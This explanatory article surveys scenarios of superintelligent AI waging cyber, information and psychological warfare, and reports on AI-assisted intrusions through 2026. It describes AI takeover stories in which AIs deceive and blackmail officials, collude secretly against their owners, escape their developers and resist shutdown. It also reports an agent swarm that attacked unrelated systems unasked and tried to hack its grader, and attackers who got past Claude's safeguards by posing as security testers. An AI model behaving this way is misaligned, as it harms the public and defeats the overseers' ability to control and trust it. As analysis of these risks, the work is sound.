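# Cyber, information and psychological warfare by superintelligent AI

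## What are cyber, information and psychological warfare, and what would superintelligence add?

Cyber, information and psychological warfare are ways to weaken an opponent in a conflict by targeting its computers, the information it receives, or the minds of its soldiers, leaders and citizens. Information and psychological warfare are very old, while cyber warfare is a few decades old. Some AI risk researchers argue that a superintelligence, meaning an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all fields that matter, could do all of this far better than any state does now. No such system is publicly known, so the argument relies on evidence from weaker AI systems and the history of human conflict. How far it holds depends a good deal on how the terms are defined.

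### Machines, information and minds

These terms overlap and have no settled definitions. As of November 2024, the US government had no official definition of information warfare, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). The Pentagon renamed its psychological operations in 2010, and some of the armed services later went back to the old name. In *What Is Information Warfare?*, the defence analyst Libicki (1995) counted seven forms of information warfare, including psychological operations and "hackerwar" (software attacks on information systems), which makes cyber and psychological warfare parts of information warfare. In a later essay, Libicki wrote that the idea had receded once people realised that no unified theory joined its parts.

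The simplest way to distinguish these activities is by their targets. Cyber warfare targets machines. It is made up of cyber operations, which are unauthorised actions through computer networks to steal, disrupt or destroy. Information warfare, in the narrow sense that is still useful, targets the supply of information, which an attacker can cut, flood or alter. Psychological warfare uses messages and acts to try to weaken an opponent's will, trust or judgement. *Psychological Warfare*, a topic page from the US research institute RAND, gives a similar definition that centres on planned propaganda aimed at the emotions and behaviour of opposing groups.

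Suppose an intruder breaks into the computers that connect calls in a country's telephone network. The break-in is a cyber operation whatever the intruder does next. If the intruder blocks every call out of one province, so that the capital does not learn for half a day what is happening there, the operation also targets the supply of information. If the intruder instead leaves the network working normally and uses it to call a garrison commander, imitating a superior's voice and ordering a withdrawal, the target is the commander's judgement, and the network is only a means of reaching the commander.

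So one act can belong to two or all three kinds of warfare. Military planners intend this overlap. The Congressional Research Service notes that a cyberattack may be used to produce psychological effects in a population or to deny an adversary its lines of communication. It also lists pamphlets and radio jamming as methods, so not every attack on information or minds needs a computer.

A government that broadcasts its views under its own name is making open propaganda, and people can discount the message because they know who sent it. An influence operation is an organised effort to change what an audience believes or does, and it is usually covert. If someone exposes a covert operation, the government behind it denies sponsoring it.

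An information operation can be secret without being false. Disinformation is deliberately false and misinformation is false by mistake, but propaganda can be true, and the Congressional Research Service says that facts sometimes work better than deception. For example, an intruder in the telephone network could leak genuine recordings of a minister's private calls through a website with no visible owner. This matters for forecasts about AI because a defence that catches only false statements would miss the leak.

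### Spying, disrupting and destroying

Cyber operations also differ in their effects. Espionage copies information, such as call records, and leaves the network working. Disruption interrupts service, for example by shutting down telephone exchanges for a day, until the attack stops or engineers restart the machines. Destruction wipes data or ruins equipment, which someone must then rebuild or replace.

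The *Cyber Operations Tracker*, run by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, lists publicly known state-sponsored incidents since 2005 and sorts them into finer categories. "Distributed denial of service", a form of disruption, means flooding a network with traffic until it stops responding. Data destruction covers malicious software that erases data or leaves a computer unusable. Sabotage covers software that interferes with a physical process, such as the electricity supply or the running of nuclear centrifuges. Its effects may be temporary, as with a power cut that ends in hours, or lasting, as with a broken centrifuge.

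Most publicly known state cyber operations are espionage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *New Entries in the CFR Cyber Operations Tracker* counts 28 state-sponsored operations that came to light in 2017. Of these, 20 were espionage, three were sabotage, two destroyed data, two flooded targets with traffic and one defaced a website. In 2019 the total was 76, again mostly espionage. These figures are old, and the Council warns that they over-represent English-speaking countries and omit operations that governments and security firms don't disclose. The undisclosed operations probably include more spying than sabotage, because sabotage that causes something like a blackout is hard to hide.

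The proportions matter because a headline about a "cyberattack" on a telephone company could mean any of the three. Espionage can also prepare for the other two. An intruder who can listen to calls through a telephone exchange may also be able to switch it off. Doing so would reveal the intrusion and end the listening, so a state with good access often has a reason to leave the network running.

### Flaws in software, and the AI that looks for them

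Intruders often get in through a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the designers meant to prevent. For example, the program that stores call records in a telephone exchange might sometimes fail to check who is asking for them. An exploit is the code or sequence of actions that takes advantage of the flaw, in this case to get the records out. A flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. The fix is called a patch. It protects only the telephone companies that install it, so a flaw can stay useful to attackers long after the maker has released a patch. Some intruders don't need a software flaw because an employee gives them a password.

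An AI model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce outputs such as text, code, images or speech. On its own, it answers a request and stops. An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps. For example, it might read a program, run a test, look at the result and decide what to try next. A model could explain the flaw in the call-record program to an engineer, while an agent could go through the whole program, find the flaw, and write either the patch or the exploit. Agents already take part in real intrusions, but nobody has shown one that is superintelligent.

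### What counts as superintelligence

The definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from original science to good judgement and dealing with other people. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* kept the substance of this definition and added a list of "superpowers" that includes hacking and social manipulation. The definition requires ability across fields. A program that finds software flaws better than any person, but cannot tell whether a frightened commander will obey an unfamiliar voice, would not meet it, though it would be a formidable weapon in cyber warfare.

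Bostrom also ruled out companies and the scientific community as superintelligences. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they do worse than one person at many tasks. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. By the same reasoning, a large intelligence agency is not a superintelligence, however many skilled people it employs. It is still the natural comparison, because the useful question is what a superintelligent attacker could do that several thousand well-funded professionals cannot.

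On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which gave "superintelligence" a second meaning in American official texts by requiring federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the order's definition, which is the existing legal definition of AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have defined. This would seem to include even an ordinary spam filter. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, points out that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old term, and that the White House science adviser is to propose a new statutory definition, so the official meaning may change again. Agencies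 are also inconsistent in their usage, and Giella found both terms on the same State Department web page. For now, a federal document about "super intelligence" in cyber defence is about AI in general, and is not evidence that the government has, or knows of, a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

### Speed, copies and skill

"Far more capable" can mean several things, and they do not help an attacker equally. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading-group guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, summarises the three forms of superintelligence he describes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, such as coordinated copies of an AI. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all.

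There are reasons to expect the first two from any AI that reaches human level. According to Bostrom's figures, as reported in the guide, electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster. This does not mean a machine would think ten million times faster, since that also depends on how many operations each thought takes. Software is also easy to copy. Copies of one AI would start with the same knowledge and could have the same goals, whereas people in an organisation have to learn their jobs individually and want different things. Some designs might also let the copies share memories.

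Suppose 10,000 copies of an AI, each as skilled as a competent human specialist, work at ten times human speed. In one hour they do 10,000 × 10 = 100,000 person-hours of work, or 50 years of full-time work for one person at 2,000 hours a year. Reading all the software in the telephone network to look for flaws is easy to split among the copies, so they could do in an hour what would take a team of 50 a year.

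Few jobs divide so neatly. As *Superintelligence 5* points out, the collective route works only where the task splits into parts, and the parts then have to spend effort on communication. Ten people who look for one fact on the internet find it only a little sooner than one person does; one person at ten times the speed finds it in a tenth of the time. A rough formula for the time a job takes, leaving out the cost of coordination, is:

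time = (step-by-step hours ÷ speed) + (divisible hours ÷ (copies × speed)) + waiting

Suppose that 100 of the 100,000 hours of work form a chain in which each step needs the result of the one before. At ten times human speed, the chain takes 10 hours, however many copies there are. Split among the copies, the other 99,900 hours of work take about one hour. If the plan also has to wait three days for a particular engineer to return from leave and log in, the total is about 83 hours, of which 72 are waiting. Doubling the number of copies would save half an hour, and doubling the speed would save five and a half hours. Psychological warfare involves a lot of this kind of waiting, because its targets listen, talk to their friends and make up their minds at human speed. Copies help more there, because 10,000 of them could hold 10,000 separate conversations at once, or run fake accounts that make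 it look as if many independent people agree.

The formula does not account for skill. If the attack depends on an idea that is beyond the kind of mind doing the work, the 100,000 person-hours may never produce it. Bostrom compares this to how a bigger troop of chimpanzees gets no closer to designing a telephone exchange.

Even for humans, it is disputed whether more labour yields more ideas. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose by roughly as much. That would mean the extra scientists added almost nothing to the total. Other commenters replied that the easy discoveries had been made first. One, who worked on graphene, said each publishable experiment had been much harder than the last. The exchange was informal and did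 not include the underlying data. But on either account the return on extra labour falls steeply, so an attacker with 10,000 copies of an AI should not count on 10,000 times the inventions. However, where an AI can test its guesses quickly and cheaply, as it often can with software, a large enough search may produce what looks afterwards like insight.

A different obstacle is the attacker's lack of facts about the target. An attacker may need to know which exchange carries the defence ministry's calls, or whether the garrison commander has orders to ring back and check. Reasoning from a distance can't settle such questions; somebody has to observe the answer, steal it or be told it. Libicki thought in 1995 that information war was extremely difficult without precise and reliable knowledge of the other side, from the way news media influence its decisions down to the details of its software.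 A superintelligence could presumably infer more than a human analyst from the same information, and it might be better at stealing what it couldn't infer. That would reduce the need for outside information but seems unlikely to remove it.

Evidence about today's AI agents applies fairly directly to speed and copies, because operators can already run many agents at once and measure what they get done. There is much less evidence about superhuman skill. Bostrom held that each form of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others. For example, a fast or numerous AI might use its 100,000 person-hours an hour to design a more skilled successor. An attacker that began with labour alone could then gain superhuman skill too, but this also assumes that extra labour advances AI research more than it seems to advance other sciences.

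### Who sets the aim

An AI could attack a telephone network because a government or group told it to (a directed AI) or because it is pursuing an aim that nobody gave it (a self-directed AI). The new federal definition refers to "human-defined objectives", so it fits directed AI but does not easily cover self-directed AI.

The relevant evidence depends on whether people direct the AI or it pursues its own goals. The history of cyber conflict and propaganda is a good guide to what people would use a directed AI for, because it shows what they have wanted from such operations. A state using one would still worry about retaliation and want to keep its access to the networks it spies on. A self-directed AI might share none of these concerns, but it would have others, such as staying hidden and keeping the computers and electricity it runs on. When a criminal uses an AI agent to break into a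 company, the attack shows some of what agents can do, but not what they would do unasked. Evidence about that comes from tests of whether AI models deceive their overseers, resist shutdown or pursue goals that their developers did not intend.

Tests of raw ability and findings about the targets are relevant to both cases. For example, if engineers can restore a telephone network by hand within a day, they can do so no matter who started the attack.

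Some cases would fall in between. An agent ordered only to listen might shut down part of the network to cover its tracks, which its operators never wanted. Victims could find it very hard to tell these cases apart. When hackers struck the French broadcaster TV5 Monde in 2015, suspicion first fell on a group calling itself the Cyber Caliphate. Months later, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, it emerged that French intelligence suspected its Russian counterparts. Investigators in that case had to work out which people were responsible, but with a capable enough AI they would also have to work out whether anyone had ordered the attack.

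## What exactly do the scenarios of a superintelligent attack claim?

In most of the well-known scenarios, an AI takes power for its own ends. In a smaller group, written largely by people who study defence policy, a state directs the AI, though the state may later lose control of it. The scenarios differ on how capable the AI has to be, and on whether it wins by breaking into computers, by persuading people or by some other means. Cyber attacks appear in nearly all the scenarios but decide the outcome in only a few.

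### Winning by skill or by numbers

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) set the pattern for these scenarios with its list of six superpowers. The AI could improve its own design, hack into software across the world, manipulate people, make a great deal of money, invent weapons and plan better than any human. It could hack to get computers and money, and manipulate people into doing what it cannot do itself. Planning, which Bostrom called strategizing, would let it coordinate these abilities and avoid any move that humans might notice in time to stop. Perfectly secure software would block only the hacking, so the AI would still have other routes to power.

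Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that the danger does not depend on superpowers. He assumed an AI no more capable than a skilled remote worker. Developing such an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Using a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he estimated that the computers used to develop the first one could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is over 100 times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces, and perhaps 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money and rent more computers.

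Karnofsky expected the AIs to behave well until they had some servers that people could not switch off. To get them, the AIs might use promises, threats or deceit to recruit people who would rent property for them, or they might make a company's own machines appear to be doing normal work. He then saw three ways to win, which the AIs could combine: build overwhelming military equipment, develop weapons such as engineered diseases, or launch a global cyber attack, infiltrating computers until they could disable or control most of everyone else's equipment. By "defeat" he meant that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He treated AI propaganda as a real but lesser worry.

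*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by the AI risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, considers an AI far more capable than people. They argue that a superintelligence built with methods like today's would have goals of its own, and that humanity would lose the resulting conflict. In their story, an AI escapes its developer, acquires money and human helpers, and releases an engineered disease. They claim to know that humanity would lose but not how, much as a chess player can be sure of losing to the best chess program without knowing which moves it will play. Showing that one kind of attack would fail therefore doesn't refute their argument. The objection that addresses it directly is that intelligence is not the same as power.

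### Winning by being trusted

In *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, American officials worry that a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" in a cyber war, and that AI could run propaganda campaigns better than intelligence agencies can. Neither happens in the ending where the AI takes over.

The AI, called Agent-5, gains power by being useful. By the end of 2027, cabinet officials, military leaders and powerful members of Congress are consulting it for hours a day. It slants its advice, trades favours, and resorts to something like blackmail only when it is sure to escape detection. It could plausibly attempt an open coup, but humans might still be able to shut it down, so it waits. It persuades the US military that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing,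 and both militaries give their AIs more control. The AIs then agree on a joint successor that secretly serves them both, and in 2030 that successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Agent-5 never needs to cut the communication networks, and doing so would have hurt its cause because it reached its human supporters through them.

Cyber conflict matters more in the other ending, in which the American company stops to fix its AI and loses its lead. With AIs of similar capability, the two countries reach a "cyberwarfare deadlock". Each hacks and sabotages the other with partial success, and American attacks, together with the precautions they force on China, slow the Chinese AI project by about 25%. When the US pulls ahead again, the slowdown rises to 40%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the group behind the scenario expected a modest lead to slow a rival without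 leaving it helpless. The dates are not quite forecasts either, since the group's own median dates ranged from 2028 to 2035 when it published *AI 2027*.

### A state that strikes first

Jim Mitre of RAND described the most explicit version of a decisive cyber attack to a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced an AI equivalent to a million programmers as capable as the top 1% of human ones.

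Mitre's first problem is a "wonder weapon". An AI might be so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that a state could launch "a splendid first cyber strike" and leave its enemy unable to retaliate with a cyber attack. The phrase echoes a term from nuclear strategy, but the enemy may still have missiles. Whether an AI could also undermine nuclear deterrence is a separate dispute.

In his testimony, Mitre also describes a second problem, a slower shift in power. There he cites historical evidence that adopting a new military technology well matters more than getting it first. He also warns that rivals might act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not it is true. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) develop this point, arguing that an all-out race is dangerous when states expect the winner to enjoy an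 overwhelming and lasting advantage. Belief in a perfect first strike could therefore help start a war even if the strike would have failed.

### Attackers that nobody can remove

The philosophers Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar argue that the takeover literature is too vague about how an AI with the wrong goals would cause large-scale damage. Their paper *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) offers a mechanism that doesn't require superintelligence. It concerns fully autonomous AI agents that plan and carry out cyber operations for a state. Dubber and Lazar found no public evidence that anyone had deployed such an agent, but they saw two reasons to expect it. A state could use one to coerce another country by threatening its electricity, fuel and water. An agent could also serve as a "dead hand" that retaliates automatically if an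 attack kills a state's leaders or cuts the state off, which would appeal to small countries that can't afford nuclear weapons. Rivalry would then push states to field these agents before testing them properly.

The catastrophe begins when a state loses control of its agent. A runaway armed drone stops when it runs out of fuel or ammunition, whereas software can copy itself, and a single AI can run across machines in different countries. Defenders would have to find every copy and could never be certain that they had. Dubber and Lazar think that removing the agent entirely might require engineers to rebuild large parts of the world's telecommunications. They imagine it staying hidden and occasionally attacking power, water or fuel systems, rather than striking a single dramatic blow.

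They concede that an AI spread across distant machines would run slowly and that current agents fail in unfamiliar situations, but they argue that fragile software can still do enormous harm. In 2017, two self-spreading programs, WannaCry and NotPetya, together did more than $14 billion of damage without any ability to adapt.

A year later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described a similar scenario in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and gave a timeframe for it. He was reacting to an incident in which a swarm of many AI agents working together attacked other organisations' computers. Nobody had asked the agents to do this, and the targets had nothing to do with their task. They also tried to hack the system that was grading their work. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm, with goals equally far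 from its developers' intentions, could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers under one controller. He thought this botnet could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

The essay came out on 12 September 2026, so the window runs from about March to September 2027. That is when the ability might exist, but an attack would also require somebody to build such a swarm and fail to control it. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the warning under a summary line that mentioned only the near end of the range, "as soon as six months". A botnet that controls the internet also differs from an attack that shuts it down, because a controller who wants to use the hijacked computers has to leave them connected.

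### Persuasion, one person at a time

Earlier in the year, Amodei had described a different danger in *The Adolescence of Technology*: an AI that people use willingly. He pointed out that some people already form delusions or romantic attachments when talking to AI models. He thought a much more capable model that had interacted with someone for years could shape all of that person's opinions, and that such models might be capable of "essentially brainwashing many (most?) people" if a ruler controlled them.

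In this scenario the AI would write separately for each person, whereas ordinary propaganda sends much the same message to everyone, and the people it targeted would have chosen to use it. Amodei also thought a ruler might be able to take over a country with AI surveillance and propaganda alone, with no clear moment when the victims knew they were under attack. He was most worried about the Chinese Communist Party, but he listed democratic governments and companies in his own industry, AI, among the possible culprits.

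### Five premises

Few of these authors list their assumptions, but the scenarios draw on the same five:

1. **Access.** The attacker gets into a large share of the computers that matter.
2. **Simultaneity.** It strikes many targets at once, before the victims can respond to the first blow.
3. **Persistence.** The damage outlasts repair, either because equipment stays broken or because the attacker keeps coming back.
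4. **Persuasion.** It can persuade or deceive people at scale, or at least the people who count.
5. **Unequal AI.** The defenders have no AI of comparable quality and quantity.

The table gives one reading of which premises each scenario needs. "Helps" means that the premise, if true, makes the scenario more likely, but the scenario could happen without it.

| Scenario | Access | Simultaneity | Persistence | Persuasion | Unequal AI |
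|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent takeover (Bostrom) | This or persuasion | Helps | Not needed | This or access | Needed |
| Takeover by numbers (Karnofsky) | Helps | Helps | Not needed | Needed | Needed, unless the AIs collude |
| Trusted adviser (*AI 2027*) | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed | Needed, unless the AIs collude |
| First cyber strike (Mitre) | Needed | Needed | Needed for a short time | Not needed | Needed |
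| Runaway military agent (Dubber and Lazar) | Needed | Not needed | Needed | Not needed | Helps |
| Internet-wide botnet (Amodei) | Needed | Helps | Needed | Not needed | Probably needed |
| Personal propaganda (Amodei) | Helps | Not needed | Not needed | Needed | Needed |

The premise about access is that an AI can break into systems, but it may not have to. In *AI 2027*, people hand over control because the AI does good work. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which an AI already controls robots, drones and the control systems of critical infrastructure. The players act as senior US national security officials and recommend a response. Better software security would do little about access that people granted on purpose.

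How long the damage has to last varies greatly between scenarios. A first strike needs to disable the enemy only until the attacker has won or secured its position, which might take only days, so it could still succeed even if engineers restored everything in a week. A runaway agent would fail if everything were restored that quickly, unless it could return.

The scenarios also differ in how many people must be persuaded. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 wins its early influence through officials, military leaders and members of Congress, and reaches the general public only in 2028, when its developer releases it. A ruler using personal AI propaganda needs to persuade much of a population. Evidence that mass propaganda rarely changes minds would therefore count heavily against the ruler's plan but less against *AI 2027*.

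Most of the scenarios assume that some actors have more powerful AI than others, but they treat this assumption quite differently. Amodei held that drones, cyber attacks and propaganda could be countered only with comparably powerful AI, and feared that whoever led in AI might use it to pull further ahead. But he also saw some hope in the same essay that cyber defence could keep up with AI attacks, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he expected the same AI systems to be among the best tools for defence. The AI Futures Project also relaxed the assumption between its two scenarios. In *AI 2027* one American company dominates, but in the follow-up, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two American rivals trail the leader by only a month.

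Defenders with equally good AI are safer only if that AI is on their side. Karnofsky responded to the hope for a balance of power by supposing that AIs everywhere, including those people relied on for protection, would coordinate against humans. The Chinese and American AIs in *AI 2027* do roughly this. These takeover stories can therefore still work if the fifth premise is false, but they then depend on separately built AIs cooperating against their owners and keeping it secret.

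The premises are not independent, because an attacker with much better AI than its victims would presumably find it easier to get in, act everywhere at once and evade removal. But the fullest version of the claim, in which one AI shuts down a country's networks, disables its defences and wins over its public, requires more than any of these scenarios. It needs access, simultaneity and persuasion together, and an outage that lasts long enough to matter without cutting the attacker off from the people it is trying to persuade.

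## How much of a cyber operation can AI carry out on its own today?

By late 2026, AI agents could do most of the work of breaking into a network and stealing from it. In November, Google reported the first case in which agents had found and exploited software flaws without a person approving any step. People still set the aims of these attacks, and much of the agents' success came from weak passwords and flaws that already had a patch.

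An intrusion has roughly four stages: the attacker chooses a target, gets in, spreads to other machines, and then takes or damages something. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected an espionage campaign in September 2025, and its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), shows unusually clearly who did what at each stage. A Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Claude is trained to avoid helping with attacks, so the operators pretended to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own.

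### Choosing a target

In that campaign, people entered the targets and Claude then explored several networks at once. The division of labour was similar in a suspected Russian operation that Anthropic described a year later in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the operators to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. They targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and had a recurring interest in military drones. The operators set those priorities, and AI searched public sources and drew up lists of people to send deceptive emails to.

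AI also makes it easier to learn about a target. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported that attackers had asked AI models to work out the management structure of the finance, security and personnel departments of large companies. One attacker tried to identify the make and model of a specific person's computer, and asked for photographs of that person using it. This can supply some of the facts that an attacker lacks, but only if there is a public trace of them.

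Many criminals find victims by searching the internet for any organisation with a weakness they know how to exploit. The choice of weakness therefore largely determines the victims, and an AI can choose a weakness without knowing anything about the organisations it attacks.

### Getting in

Anthropic timed one break-in from the 2025 campaign. Claude spent one to four hours mapping the target's systems, finding a flaw, and writing and testing an exploit. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack, and Claude then broke in. The group relied mostly on standard, freely available tools of the kind that security firms use, and built its own software to connect them to Claude.

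Google's reports over the following year show how the approval step disappeared. The May 2026 edition described the first zero-day exploit that Google's analysts believed an attacker had developed with AI. They inferred this from the code, which had an invented severity score and the textbook-like explanatory notes typical of AI-written programs. A group of criminals had planned to use the exploit on many victims at once, and Google thought it might have stopped them by alerting the software's maker. The exploit bypassed only the second login check on a tool for administering computers, so the attacker still needed a valid user's password.

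On 8 September, Google had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack on a real target, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). Ten weeks later, it had seen one. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes the system used, which Google named exploit_agent. It monitors widely used software for patches. When a developer releases one, several AI agents compare the old code with the new, work out what the patch fixed, write an exploit for the flaw and run it. Google's analysts found the system on a server the hackers had left exposed. The server also held victims' data, which pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites.

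This change is important, but narrower than "fully automated" suggests. The system depended on a software maker publishing a fix first, and a website that installed the fix at once would probably have been safe. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that Google thinks attackers may find working from patches more efficient than hunting for zero-days, because a patch limits how much code they have to study. People also built the system and connected it to AI models, and they presumably decided which software it should watch. A school or entertainment website is also a much easier target than a defence ministry.

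Still, defenders now have little time to install a patch before attacks begin. Two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software became public in late August 2026, and security researchers used AI models to write working exploits within a day. Four days after the disclosure, according to Riley, attackers who had probably used AI to write their exploits began a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations. AI also produces many faulty exploits. On 21 October, developers patched two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and Otto reports that most did not work.

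Google also counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. AI may well explain part of the rise. But the count includes zero-days exploited without AI, and it depends on how many attacks defenders notice.

### The Swiss and Italian warnings

In *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, published on 24 November 2026, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the country's first such attacks. They had hit companies and operators of critical infrastructure in at least two sectors, and every attack the agency knew of had succeeded. The NCSC said that such agents exploit easily guessed passwords and known flaws in internet-connected systems, need a fraction of the time a person would, and can switch to another known method when a defence stops them. It told organisations to install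 critical patches on exposed systems within 24 hours.

Two days later the agency's director, Florian Schütz, gave slightly different figures to the Swiss broadcaster SRF. He said there were five confirmed cases and four break-ins, according to *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (Constantin, 2026). Three of the five targets were infrastructure operators, and the attackers breached two of them. There were no major outages, and Schütz did not know who was responsible.

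Italy's national incident response team had issued a similar warning the day before the Swiss one, saying that AI agents can compromise many systems within a few hours (Italpress, *L'ACN lancia l'allarme*, 2026). *AI Agents Are Now Hacking Critical Infrastructure on Their Own* (Faisal, 2026) gives second-hand details of one Italian case, in which a coordinating agent assigned tasks to five others that together covered every stage from finding flaws to keeping access to the network. It also reports that the team listed 81 flaws it had linked to the campaigns, and advised organisations to disconnect or isolate any exposed system they could not patch right away. Andrea Quacivi, the head of Italy's cybersecurity agency, told executives that outdated technology could now be fatal and that they had to deal with it immediately (Sky TG24, *Attacchi hacker in Italia, trovate tracce d'azione di agenti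 AI*, 2026).

Neither country's account depends on the agents having superhuman skill. A competent IT department can replace a weak password or install a patch, and Schütz pointed out that agents "cannot get into a system" without a flaw. But an attacker can now check many more systems for such flaws in an afternoon. In the terms used earlier, these attacks are evidence about speed and copies more than about quality of thought.

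### Spreading and staying hidden

Once inside, an intruder looks for passwords and access keys that open other machines. In the 2025 espionage campaign, a person had to authorise this step as well. Claude then collected credentials, worked out which systems each one opened, and mapped the network. People made the final decisions about access to particularly sensitive systems.

Criminals have moved faster, with fewer pauses for approval. In a case from Google's September 2026 report, an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and ran several AI agents from there. The agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours and dealt with technical problems without an operator. Their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own addresses. However, AI did not carry out the whole operation, since the attacker deployed the agents only after the first break-in.

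Other intrusions have been faster. In one described in Anthropic's 2026 report, criminals using Claude went from a single stolen developer key to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In one case from the PaperCut campaign, the attackers gained administrator rights over an organisation's network within minutes of first getting into it.

The suspected Russian operation put more effort into staying hidden. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malicious software and, if so, rewrote the software until they no longer did. In the past, a defender who learned to recognise an attacker's tools forced the attacker to spend time and money on new ones. Anthropic thinks capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", rebuild their tools faster than defenders can learn to spot them.

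This supports part of the persistence premise, because blocking one version of a tool no longer gains the defender much time. It doesn't show that an agent could survive a thorough clean-up, in which the victim replaces the affected machines and cancels every stolen password.

Most agents are less stealthy. Google found that attack tools that run without supervision leave a noisy trail, which for now makes them easier to detect. This is a serious drawback for a spy who wants to read a ministry's email for years, but it matters less to a thief who can finish before anyone checks the alarms. Faisal mentions an FBI alert about AI-powered attacks, some of which took under three hours.

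### Taking and damaging

In the 2025 campaign, Claude worked most independently when stealing data. In Anthropic's example, it spent two to six hours in a victim's database, copying account details and sorting them by their value to an intelligence service. A person then spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take. Sorting used to limit espionage, because an agency can steal far more than its analysts can read.

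In the suspected Russian operation, AI extracted and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The operators took more than 300,000 national identity records, and registry data on over half a million companies, from one government technology authority in North Africa. In a criminal operation, a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software supplier and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then copied login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

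That last case comes closest to the wide access that the takeover scenarios assume. All 200 organisations had trusted the same supplier, so the attacker did not have to defeat each one's defences separately.

All of these operations ended in theft. Criminals who broke into an energy company claimed they could control the current in its customers' home car chargers, but Anthropic reports this only as a claim. The lack of sabotage is only weak evidence that agents are incapable of it, because spies and extortionists usually want the victim's systems to keep running. An agent with full control of a company's cloud systems could presumably delete the data it had copied. Damaging physical equipment is harder because the attacker has to understand the particular machines and their safety devices.

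### What people still contribute

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work in the 2025 campaign and that people supplied 10–20% of the total effort. It based this on the pattern and pace of requests to Claude, which peaked at several operations per second. These percentages measure shares of the labour, not whose contribution decided whether a break-in succeeded.

Suppose the estimate is right and measures hours of work that people would otherwise have done themselves. A team that now does only 20% of the work on each operation can run 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 times as many operations as before. At 10%, it can run 10 times as many. To run 1,000 times as many, the attacker would have to cut the human share to 0.1%, which in practice means no longer approving individual attacks. exploit_agent matters, even though its victims were ordinary websites, because the number of attacks no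 longer depends on how many people are available to approve them.

The approvals did serve a purpose in 2025, because Claude often overstated its findings. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Until recently, skilled hackers often had to guide AI during attacks or correct its mistakes, according to *Politico*, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight*.

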